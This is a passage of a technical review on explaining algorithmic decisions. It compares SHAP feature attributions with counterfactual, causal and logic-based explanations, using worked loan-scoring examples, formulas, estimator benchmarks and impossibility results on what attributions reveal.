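# Explaining Algorithmic Decisions Faithfully: SHAP Compared with Counterfactual, Causal and Logic-Based Methods

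## Decisions, explanations and what faithfulness means

Banks, hospitals and advertisers use predictive models to estimate things they cannot observe yet, such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient will have complications after surgery. A predictive model is a program that turns facts about a case into a number. Developers usually fit it to past records by machine learning instead of writing its rules by hand, and many of the resulting models are too large for anyone to understand by reading them. Explainable machine learning is the study of why such a model gave a particular case its result.

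The field's most widely used method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), gives each input a number for its share of the result. In *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models that predict how operations turn out, 26 of the 56 studies that used an explanation method used SHAP. Critics argue that its numbers can misstate why a system acted as it did. Some prefer to look for changes to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Others want explanations to reflect how the inputs influence one another in the real world. Still others use formal logic to find a sufficient set, a smallest set of inputs that, when held fixed, guarantees the same output whatever the other inputs are.

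The dispute has legal consequences. A US lender that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons, and the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, requires that those reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty still applies, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. In Europe, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data were used in the assessment and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have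 changed the result.

### From application to decision

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in a current account. These three facts are the model's inputs, called features. The model returns a score, which in lending is commonly an estimated probability of default. Suppose her score is 12% and she wants to borrow $10,000 for a year from a bank that charges 6% interest and loses half the principal when a borrower defaults.

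The bank uses her 12% default probability to decide whether to lend. If she repays, it earns $600, and if she defaults, it loses $5,000. Its expected profit is 0.88 × $600 − 0.12 × $5,000 = −$72, so it denies the loan. At 9% interest, the expected profit is 0.88 × $900 − 0.12 × $5,000 = $192, so it approves the loan. The bank breaks even at a default probability of about 10.7% at the lower rate and 15.3% at the higher one. Her features and score are the same in both cases, but the decision, meaning the action the system takes, is different.

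A bank can deny credit to someone who, by its own estimate, will very probably repay, so predicting default and denying credit are different outputs. For this reason, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2022), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, treat explaining a prediction and explaining a decision as separate tasks. They concede that the difference often matters little, but it matters for explanation. A system may also combine several models before it acts. A retailer choosing whom to send a promotion might multiply each customer's probability of buying by the likely size of the purchase, which can rank customers differently than probability alone.

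The acceptance threshold can change even when the model does not. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies settings where people compete for a limited resource. If many rejected applicants in such a setting raise their scores by following the advice they received, the threshold rises, and someone who followed the advice exactly can be rejected again.

Explaining a score can differ from explaining the decision based on it. Suppose the loan applicant, who scored 12% at age 32, would have scored 11% at 34. This change in age affects her score but not the decision, since both scores are above the 10.7% threshold. A truthful answer to "why 12%?" would mention her age, but a truthful answer to "why was I refused?" would not if her age makes no difference to the refusal, either alone or in combination with other features.

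### What the explanations look like

A post-hoc explanation is produced after a model is built, usually by altering the model's inputs and recording its outputs. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read, but an analyst who has to account for a system already in use cannot always do this.

SHAP is a feature attribution method, meaning that it gives each feature a number for its contribution or importance. If the average score is 8%, an attribution for the applicant who scores 12% might assign +3 percentage points to her balance, +2 to her income and −1 to her age, which add up to the 4-point difference. A SHAP value is a feature's average effect on the score across all possible orders of revealing the features to the model.

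A counterfactual explanation is a smallest set of features that would change the decision if they took stated values. For example, the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant's balance had been $14,000. "Smallest" means that changing only some of the features in the set to those values would not change the decision. If the decision changes only when income and balance both change, the pair is the explanation, and a set that also includes age is not one, because age is unnecessary. One decision can have several counterfactual explanations.

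Both kinds of explanation need a substitute for a feature's actual value, because most models cannot accept a blank. To find out what the balance contributed, an analyst has to use a different balance or average over many. These substitutes are called reference values, the baseline or the background. They affect the explanation, because an income is low only in comparison with other incomes. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that a manager reviewing a rejected application may only need to know that the applicant's income was below average. The applicant, who wants to know how to get credit, may find a comparison with similar people whose applications succeeded more useful.

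### Faithful, plausible and useful

Researchers have often conflated the different ways in which an explanation can be good. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Most later work on language models starts from this distinction. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge would be better off with an obviously poor explanation of the prediction than with one that sounds right but misrepresents the model.

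An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove a model's answer. When the answer is correct, the system highlights random meaningful words, and when it is wrong, random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted commas, and they make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The system would therefore score well in an experiment that measured only how well people did their task.

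An explanation can also be faithful to a system without being useful to the person who receives it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues consider a system that warns a man that he has a high risk of heart attack and explains that it would not have warned him if he were not male. The explanation may be true of the system, but he cannot act on it. An auditor checking how the system treats men and women might find it very useful.

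Jacovi and Goldberg wrote of the model's "reasoning process", which is hard to determine. Two programs can return the same output for every input but get there by different steps, so testing them on inputs can't tell them apart. More recent work on attributions often uses a weaker definition that can be checked. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. This definition makes no claim about the model's inner workings. That is probably a small loss for a loan applicant or a regulator, who wants to know how the outcome depended on the application.

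Even on this narrower definition, faithfulness is usually a matter of degree. An explanation that reduces a complicated model to a few numbers loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input where the explanation fails. Jacovi and Goldberg thought the steady supply of such counterexamples unproductive and asked for graded measures instead. The argument is weaker against a single counterfactual. Whether a balance of $14,000 would have changed the decision is a yes-or-no question that we can answer by running the system once. Checking that a set of several features contains nothing superfluous takes one run for each smaller combination, or six runs for a set of three.

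A counterfactual that passes this check can still mislead. The applicant who hears that she needs $14,000 plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Günther and colleagues point out that she is assuming a balance above $14,000 would do no harm, and that the advice will still hold once her age and income have changed. The counterfactual covers neither assumption, and either may be false with a complicated model such as a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote or average their outputs). Calling the explanation unfaithful would be odd, because the one thing it asserted was true, but she was relying on a stronger claim that nobody had checked.

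Shanklin and colleagues observe that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so it requires a definite claim that can be accurate or inaccurate. A list of attributions doesn't come with one. A reader can take it as a prediction of how the score would move if each feature changed, as a ranking of the features, or just as a selection of the few that matter. The same list may be right on one reading and wrong on another, which is one reason formal tests of faithfulness disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

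### Causes inside the system and causes in the world

The claim that a low balance caused the denial is a causal claim, but it is unusually easy to test. Anyone with access to the bank's system can change the balance on the application from $4,000 to $14,000, leave everything else the same and run it again. The claim that a different job would have kept someone solvent can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun a person's life.

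Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the point precise by distinguishing a person's true features from the inputs the algorithm receives. The two are normally the same, but an experimenter can set an input to a value the person does not have, and the output will depend only on the input. This requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that inputs cause outputs, which is true of any program, so the experimenter does not need to know how income, age and savings affect one another among real people.

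However, such an experiment reveals nothing about the world. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, compare a model to a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. "If he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him" may describe her belief accurately, but it is not evidence for astrology. Martens and Provost give a milder example from a real classifier in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. The classifier labelled a web page as adult content, but the label disappeared if they removed six words, including "welcome". That word does not make a page pornographic, but the model had learned to associate it with adult sites, which often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age.

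The distinction matters in practice when people act on an explanation. Recourse means what a person could do to get a different decision. Suppose the refused applicant borrows $10,000 from her sister, reapplies the next day with $14,000 in the account and gets the loan. She has changed the input and the decision, but her ability to repay has, if anything, got worse. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, which is getting the desired decision, from improvement, which is a change in the underlying condition the model is meant to predict. According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), existing recourse methods are typically designed only to change the prediction, so they can recommend ways to game the model.

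Wachter and colleagues thought explanations need not always include a causal model of the world, partly because such models are hard to build and harder to convey to a lay audience. One use they had in mind was checking the data for mistakes, where changing one input at a time makes sense. If a clerk typed $4,000 instead of $14,000, correcting the entry changes only that input, and the counterfactual describes exactly what will happen. Saving the extra $10,000 takes years and changes other inputs along the way, so the counterfactual may not describe the result.

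### Where the methods came from

People have demanded that computer systems explain their conclusions since at least MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infectious diseases. The current debate grew out of three later papers with rather different purposes.

In 2014, Martens and Provost defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal from a page changes the page's class. They had in mind advertisers who did not want their brands to appear on objectionable pages and needed to know why a classifier had blocked a particular page. A weight for every word would have been useless to a manager because the vocabulary had tens of thousands of words or more.

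Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP accounts for the difference between a model's prediction for a particular case and what it would predict on average if nothing about the case were known. Several researchers had already used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, for similar purposes. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods had a common form, and that only Shapley values met three conditions they considered desirable.

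Wachter and colleagues approached the subject in the same year through European data protection law. They wanted an explanation that a company could give to the person affected without disclosing how its model worked, and that would help the person understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. In their example, an applicant is told that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. Their formal definition, though, refers to a change in the score, while the line of work begun by Martens and Provost continued to focus on the decision.

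In a 2022 *MIS Quarterly* article, Fernández-Loría and colleagues then compared SHAP and counterfactual explanations of the same decisions. They concluded that importance weights are poorly suited to explaining what a system decides. Provost co-wrote both this article and the 2014 paper, so the comparison comes from proponents of counterfactual explanations. Still, they credit SHAP with a solid theoretical basis for explaining predictions, and say that such methods were not designed to explain decisions.

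If that is right, some of the disagreement over these methods arises because they answer different questions. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) compares explanations to statistics such as an average, which summarise one aspect of something complicated and leave out the rest. It urges researchers to state which specific question a method answers. A comparison of SHAP with its rivals therefore needs to establish what each kind of explanation tells us about the model and when that is true.

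## How SHAP divides a score among features

SHAP treats the features of a case as a team and the score as the team's earnings, which it divides using a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the rule with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's contribution is the profit with her minus the profit without her, but this depends on who else is there. For example, a waiter adds a lot if there is a cook but nothing otherwise. Shapley's rule pays each employee her average contribution over all the orders in which the staff could arrive.

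### From a model to a game

To turn a model into a game of this kind, the analyst must define a value function, v(S), which is the score one would expect knowing only the features in the set S. For the loan applicant in the earlier example, v is 8% when S is empty and 12% when S contains her age, income and balance. To calculate v for her balance alone, the analyst keeps her $4,000 balance and fills in age and income from the reference values. With 100 past applicants as the reference, the analyst runs the model 100 times, each time with her balance and a different past applicant's age and income, and averages the scores.

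Lundberg and Lee originally defined v(S) as the average score among people who share the features in S. Since that is hard to estimate, they suggested approximating it by ignoring any dependence between the features in S and the rest, as the calculation above does. Researchers still disagree about whether to use these marginal averages, conditional ones or causal ones, and the choice matters when features are correlated.

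### The formula and its axioms

With d features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when feature i joins the features in S. The first is a weight. It equals the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all d features arrive in random order. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

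Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions for every possible v. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list them in a survey of attribution methods:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v of all the features minus v of none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
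- Additivity: if v is the sum of two games, each feature's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

A SHAP value is what the feature contributes by itself plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. This follows from the proof of uniqueness, which uses the fact that any v is a sum of simple games. Each game has a fixed value when all the features in a particular group are present, and zero otherwise. Features outside the group get zero by the dummy condition, and those inside must split that value equally by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, a feature's SHAP value is the sum of its shares across these games. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) reaches a similar result using functional ANOVA, a statistical technique that splits a function into separate effects and interactions.

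Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from three conditions on explanations that add a base value and one number for each feature present. The first is that the sum must equal the score, and the second is that absent features must get zero. The third, consistency, is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features, its attribution must not fall. Some common measures of feature importance in decision trees violate consistency.

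Shapley values depend on the choice of v, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. They want to replace SHAP's v with one derived from logic. The uniqueness theorem shows that there is one fair way to divide the total once v is chosen, so it does not establish a single correct set of attributions for a model.

### Completeness and linearity

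Two properties matter most in the later debate over what SHAP values can tell us. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) define both in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Completeness is the efficiency condition applied to a model: the attributions add up to the gap between this case's score and the average score over the reference values. If f is the model, x the case and X a case drawn from the reference values, then

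Σ φᵢ(f, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where E stands for the average. Linearity concerns models without interactions, whose score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … For these models, each feature's attribution must be what it would be if its own function were the whole model:

φᵢ(f, x) = φᵢ(fᵢ, xᵢ)

This demands less than Shapley's additivity, which covers sums of any games whatever.

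The two properties determine the attributions for every model of this form. If fᵢ were the whole model, completeness would give its only feature the entire difference between its output and its average output, so φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)]. Suppose a credit model lowers the estimated default risk by 0.1 percentage points for every $1,000 of balance, and the average balance is $9,000. A balance of $4,000 is $5,000 below average, so it gets +0.5 points, whatever the applicant's age and income.

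### A calculation with three features

Fernández-Loría and colleagues work through a score that does have interactions:

score = A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3

Each of the three features is either 0 or 1. The case has all three at 1 and scores 22, while the reference is all zeros and scores 0. A3 adds nothing by itself but adds 10 for each other feature that is also 1.

Consider the order A1, A3, A2. Revealing A1 raises the score from 0 to 1. Revealing A3 raises it to 11, because the product of A1 and A3 now counts, and revealing A2 takes it from 11 to 22. The contributions are 1 for A1, 10 for A3 and 11 for A2. There are six possible orders:

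| Order | A1 | A2 | A3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 |
| A1, A3, A2 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 22 |
| A2, A1, A3 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 |
| A2, A3, A1 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| A3, A1, A2 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 22 |
| A3, A2, A1 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 22 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 |

The SHAP values are 6, 6 and 10, which add up to 22 as completeness requires. The equal-shares argument gives the same answer faster. A1 gets 1 from its own term and half of the 10 from its product with A3, which makes 6. A2 gets 6 in the same way. A3 has no term of its own, so it gets half of each product, or 5 + 5 = 10.

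### Computing the values for larger models

The formula requires v for every subset of the features, and d features have 2^d subsets. Three features have eight subsets, 20 have about a million, and 30 have about a billion. Calculating v for each subset means running the model once for every reference case. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features, unless the model has a structure that allows a shortcut.

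Permutation sampling averages over a random sample of the orders. The estimates are right on average, but two runs on the same case can give different values, and halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Checking completeness does not show whether the sample is large enough. Every row of the table above adds up to 22, including the first, which gives A3 twice its correct value.

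Sampling becomes much more accurate if the program also uses the reverse of every order it draws. In the example, A1, A2, A3 gives contributions of 1, 1 and 20, and the reverse gives 11, 11 and 0. These average to the exact Shapley values of 6, 6 and 10, as do the other two pairs of opposite orders. Practitioners used such pairing for years without a general theory of why it worked so well, until Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any value function is the sum of two parts. When the present and absent features are swapped, one part changes sign and the other stays the same. Shapley values depend only on the part that changes sign, and pairing cancels out the other. One pair is enough here because no term involves more than two features, but a score with three-way interactions would generally need more.

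KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own method for arbitrary models, turns the calculation into a regression. It looks for the numbers φᵢ whose sum over the features in S comes closest to v(S) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, across many sets S. Each set has the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. For the empty set and the full set the weight is infinite, so the fit has to match them exactly, which guarantees completeness. If the regression covers every set, its solution is exactly the Shapley values. With three features, all the remaining sets have equal weight, and the best fit is again 6, 6 and 10. It is not a close fit, though. It predicts a score of 10 when only A3 is present, and the true score is 0.

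In practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of the sets, so its output approximates the Shapley values of the chosen v, and larger samples give better approximations. Recent methods are more accurate for the same number of model runs, often because they fit interactions as well as single features, as *PolySHAP* (2026) does. Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on eight problems with a budget of about 100 evaluations per feature. Their own method, OddSHAP, ranked first on four and second on the other four. On a health survey with 79 features, its mean squared error was about a sixtieth of that of permutation sampling and a tenth of that of LeverageSHAP, an improved KernelSHAP. An analyst who uses the older methods with a small sample may therefore be reporting a lot of avoidable noise.

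### Shortcuts for decision trees

Many models in finance and medicine are ensembles of decision trees, for which Shapley values can be calculated much faster. A tree sends each case through a series of splits, such as "income below $40,000?", to a leaf that holds a score. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a case reaches it, so an algorithm can calculate each leaf's part of the Shapley values without listing every subset of features. It can then add up the results over all leaves and trees because Shapley values are additive. Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP, which works this way and has two versions.

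Interventional TreeSHAP calculates the marginal values exactly for the reference cases it receives. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no reference cases. When it reaches a split on a feature outside S, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. It uses no random sampling, so repeated runs agree, but its v only roughly approximates the conditional average.

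According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026), the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is fast, even though it can give different explanations for equivalent trees. This is a weakness if an explanation is supposed to describe a model's behaviour, because equivalent trees return the same score for every input.

Computation time is less of an obstacle than it was. Wettenstein and colleagues rewrote the path-dependent calculation as an integral that can be computed to machine precision with eight evaluation points. On an ordinary processor, their method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP across 12 benchmark models. They have merged the code into XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles, and the standard SHAP software calls XGBoost's code to explain XGBoost models.

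Computing SHAP values for very large tree ensembles can still be slow. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per case on five text-classification datasets, with ensembles of 24,000 to 181,000 leaves. A variant called Linear TreeSHAP took 7 to 87 milliseconds, but Wettenstein and colleagues warn that it is numerically unstable. Completeness is a useful check here, because an exact algorithm whose values fail to add up must have made rounding errors.

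*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that exact algorithms also exist for linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks, among others. For deep neural networks in general, analysts often use DeepSHAP, which passes contributions backwards through the network layer by layer. DeepSHAP is exact in special cases, including linear models, but is otherwise a heuristic.

### How LIME differs

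LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, is easy to confuse with KernelSHAP because it also produces a list of feature attributions. It makes altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. *midr* (2025) calls this a local surrogate model. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights do not yield Shapley values, so its attributions can violate completeness or consistency. KernelSHAP's weights have little to do with resemblance. With ten features, it gives a copy that keeps one original value as much weight as a copy that keeps nine, and 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, stress that SHAP does not approximate a model near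 the case, contrary to a common belief. LIME's attributions describe how the score varies among similar inputs, while SHAP's divide up the difference in score between the case and a reference that may be very unlike it.

### What the user has to choose

The choice of reference has the most obvious effect. If the reference for the same score of 22 changes from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1), so that A3 is already present, the reference score is still 0 and the gap is still 22. But A3 now has the same value in the case and the reference, so it gets nothing, while A1 and A2 each add 11 in every order. The SHAP values therefore change from 6, 6 and 10 to 11, 11 and 0. If half the reference cases are (0, 0, 0) and half are (0, 0, 1), the SHAP values are the averages of these results, which are 8.5, 8.5 and 5.

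Each of the three answers is correct for its own comparison. If nearly everyone has A3, it does not distinguish this case from most others, even if the model relies on it heavily.

Using zero as the default reference value can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model in which gender gets an attribution of 0 for a man if men are coded as 0, and −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the model's predictions are the same. Using the average as the reference removes this discrepancy, although no real person has the average value of a yes/no feature.

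A complete method needs a reference, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows with a short proof. If a model returns 5 for every input, no feature affects its score, so each should get zero. But without a reference to subtract, the attributions would have to add up to 5.

SHAP values also depend on the scale of the model's output. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, adds up terms on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the reference applicant has log-odds of −4, which is a 1.8% chance of default, and that a missed payment adds 1 and a recent bankruptcy adds 3. The features don't interact on the log-odds scale, so the missed payment gets a SHAP value of 1 for everyone who has one. They do interact on the probability scale, so the missed payment gets 2.9 percentage points for an applicant with no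 bankruptcy and 13 points for an applicant with one.

Finally, the user decides what counts as a feature. Suppose a score contains the term 12·A·B·C, all three features equal 1, and their reference values are 0. SHAP gives each feature 4 from this term. If the user merges A and B into one feature, SHAP gives 6 to the pair and 6 to C.

The way the data represent a feature can matter even more. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained a model that uses Virginia census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. Grouping ages into 12 bands for the explanation, without changing the model, reduced that weight to 0.37 and moved age to fifth place. Merging the White category with either the Asian or the Black category could bring the importance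 of race close to zero. Hwang and colleagues point out that a lender could use such ordinary-looking choices to hide its reliance on a protected characteristic.

Sarpong and Commey therefore want anyone who publishes attributions to report the assumptions behind them, and they offer a ten-item checklist for doing so. Without knowing the reference, the scale and the grouping, a reader cannot tell what the SHAP values measure.

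### What the division establishes

Once the user has made these choices, exact SHAP values divide the whole gap between this score and the average score over the reference values. Sampled values approximate that division. In an additive model, meaning one without interactions, each exact value is what the feature's own function contributes to the gap, even if that function is nonlinear. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that this holds for the marginal version of SHAP even when the features depend on one another.

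SHAP loses information about interactions because it includes their effects in the values of single features. In the three-feature score, A3's value of 10 comes entirely from its products with A1 and A2, but a feature that added 10 to the score by itself would have the same SHAP value. Bordt and von Luxburg developed an extension, n-Shapley values, that reports interactions among up to n features separately. They applied it to a random forest that predicted income and found that the forest relied on interactions among many features at once.

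## What a SHAP value says about changing a feature

A SHAP value compares a case with the reference values. Someone who wants a different score usually wants to compare the case with the same case after one feature is changed. The two comparisons can give different results even in a simple model. In the credit model where each extra $1,000 of balance lowers the estimated default risk by 0.1 percentage points, an applicant with the average balance gets a SHAP value of zero for balance, even though saving another $1,000 would lower her estimated risk by 0.1 percentage points.

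Bilodeau and colleagues proved that when models are flexible enough, someone who reads SHAP values may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the score responds to a change in a feature. The same is true of every other attribution method that is complete and linear.

### Models that share a SHAP value

The difficulty appears even in a model with a single feature x. Suppose the case has x = 0 and the reference values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. By completeness, the SHAP value of x is the score at 0 minus the average score over the reference values.

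| Model | Score near x = 0 | Average score | SHAP value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | rises | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | flat | 0 | 0 |
| x + 8·max(0, x − 0.5) | rises | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8·max(0, x − 0.5) | flat | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −x + 8·max(0, x − 0.5) | falls | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The term 8·max(0, x − 0.5) is zero until x reaches 0.5 and then rises steeply. It has no effect on the score near x = 0, but it raises the average score by half a point and so lowers the SHAP value by the same amount. The last three models have the same SHAP value but respond to a small increase in x in three different ways. Replacing the 8 with −8 would change all three SHAP values to +0.5, and other multipliers could produce any value.

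### The impossibility theorem

Suppose an applicant has only the list of attributions and wants to know whether raising her balance by up to $1,000 would raise or lower her score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test, in which she applies some rule to the list to conclude that the score rises or falls. The rule can be as simple as reading the sign of balance's attribution or as complex as a second machine-learning model.

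The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability, across all models whose score falls, that it answers "falls". Its specificity is the lowest probability, across all models whose score rises, that it answers "rises". Each figure is therefore a minimum that the rule achieves on every such model. Someone who ignores the attributions and guesses "falls" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two figures add up to 1 for anyone who guesses this way, whatever percentage they use.

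The theorem makes two assumptions. Some of the reference values must lie outside the neighbourhood of the case that the question is about. The class of models must also be rich enough for a model to behave in either way inside the neighbourhood and take other shapes outside it. Piecewise linear functions like those in the table are rich enough, and neural networks easily are. Under these assumptions, for any rule applied to any complete and linear attributions,

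sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A rule that is sure to catch 90% of falls can therefore promise to recognise no more than 10% of rises.

The proof extends the construction in the table to many features. It uses two models without interactions, one whose score rises with balance near the case and one whose score falls. Each model is a sum of one function per feature, so completeness and linearity force each attribution to equal the feature's function at the case minus that function's average over the reference values. Adding a bump or dip to a function outside the neighbourhood of the case changes its average but not its values near the case. Suitable bumps and dips therefore give the two models identical attributions for every feature, and any rule that infers the direction from the attributions has the same input for both. If the rule outputs "falls" with probability p, it is right about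 the falling model with probability p and about the rising one with probability 1 − p.

None of this depends on interactions between features, sampling error or a badly chosen reference. The SHAP values in the table are exact, and each correctly measures how far the score is from the average.

### Integrated Gradients

The theorem also covers Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for neural networks that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the case x. For each feature, it averages the slope of the score along the way and multiplies that by the distance the feature has travelled:

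IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Integrated Gradients is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), and it is linear because slopes and averages are linear. For the score A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3 and an all-zero baseline, it gives 6, 6 and 10, the same as SHAP. The two methods differ on other functions, such as A1²·A2. If both features go from 0 to 1, SHAP splits the credit equally, while Integrated Gradients gives two thirds to A1.

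The purpose of Integrated Gradients is clearest when a score levels off. If the score equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 credits x with 1 at x = 2, the full amount by which x has raised the score. The slope there is zero, which seems to give x no credit but correctly indicates that raising x further would do nothing.

The baseline also causes problems. Image analysts often use a black picture, and a dark pixel that matches it gets zero credit, however much it matters to the picture's meaning, because xⱼ − x′ⱼ is zero. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) calls this baseline blindness and notes that the method's guarantees hold only for the chosen baseline and path. As with SHAP, changing the baseline can change the explanation qualitatively, according to *FRInGe* (2026). One common remedy, Expected Gradients, averages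 the results over many baselines drawn from the data. This makes the explanation less arbitrary, but the averaged attributions are still complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem still applies.

### Typical models and small changes

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also averaged over a simple family of polynomial models. With reference values that average zero, the attribution pointed in the wrong direction with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. For example, the score ax + bx² has slope a at x = 0, but its SHAP value there is −b/3 with the reference values used in the table. If a and b are independent and each is as likely to be positive as negative, the SHAP value and the slope will have opposite signs half the time.

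Shrinking the change does not help, because the bumps can lie just outside any neighbourhood, however small. Unlike a SHAP value, a nonzero gradient (the slope of the score at the case) always gives the right direction for a small enough change if the model is differentiable. How small the change must be depends on how sharply the score curves, which the gradient does not measure. The gradient is also useless for decision trees, because their scores are flat everywhere except at the splits.

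Bilodeau and colleagues then ran experiments with neural networks, in work published between 2022 and 2024. For each dataset they trained the network ten times and examined 20 test cases per network. One task was recourse, which meant using the attributions to tell which way to move a feature to get a better score. The other was detecting spurious features, which meant using the attributions to judge whether the score was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as chance. On tabular data, simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case were sometimes better, but on images every method was close to chance.

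With 200 network-and-case pairs per dataset, these tests are too small to rank the methods precisely. The networks came from ordinary training, so the tests do show that problems aren't limited to contrived functions. They don't show how SHAP would perform on the tree ensembles that lenders and hospitals often use.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose a simpler approach. An analyst who can state what they want to know about a model can usually find out by running it. To learn whether the score rises with balance near a given case, they can sample slightly altered versions of the case, run the model on each and compare the scores.

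They estimate that this takes about 20,000 model evaluations for ten features. Exact SHAP values with 100 reference cases would take about 100,000, though sampling reduces that. Narrow questions need far fewer evaluations, and checking a single change takes only one. A claim about a whole region takes more to check because exceptions may be hard to find. If the score moves the wrong way at 1% of the points in a region, 300 random queries have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those points.

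The approach requires access to the model, which the bank has and the applicant does not. It also requires knowing which features to query. A developer who doesn't know which of 200 features matter cannot query every combination, so ranking them by SHAP value might seem a sensible place to start.

A cancer model shows how that can go wrong. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) examined a tree ensemble that predicted whether bladder cancer would return, using data on 435 trial patients. For each patient, they moved one feature at a time to the next-worse value in the data, kept the rest fixed and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They also calculated the correlation between each feature's values and its SHAP values.

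| Feature | Predicted risk fell when the feature got worse | Correlation of feature with its SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | −0.66 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | −0.85 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | −0.78 |
| Age | 40.0% | +0.34 |
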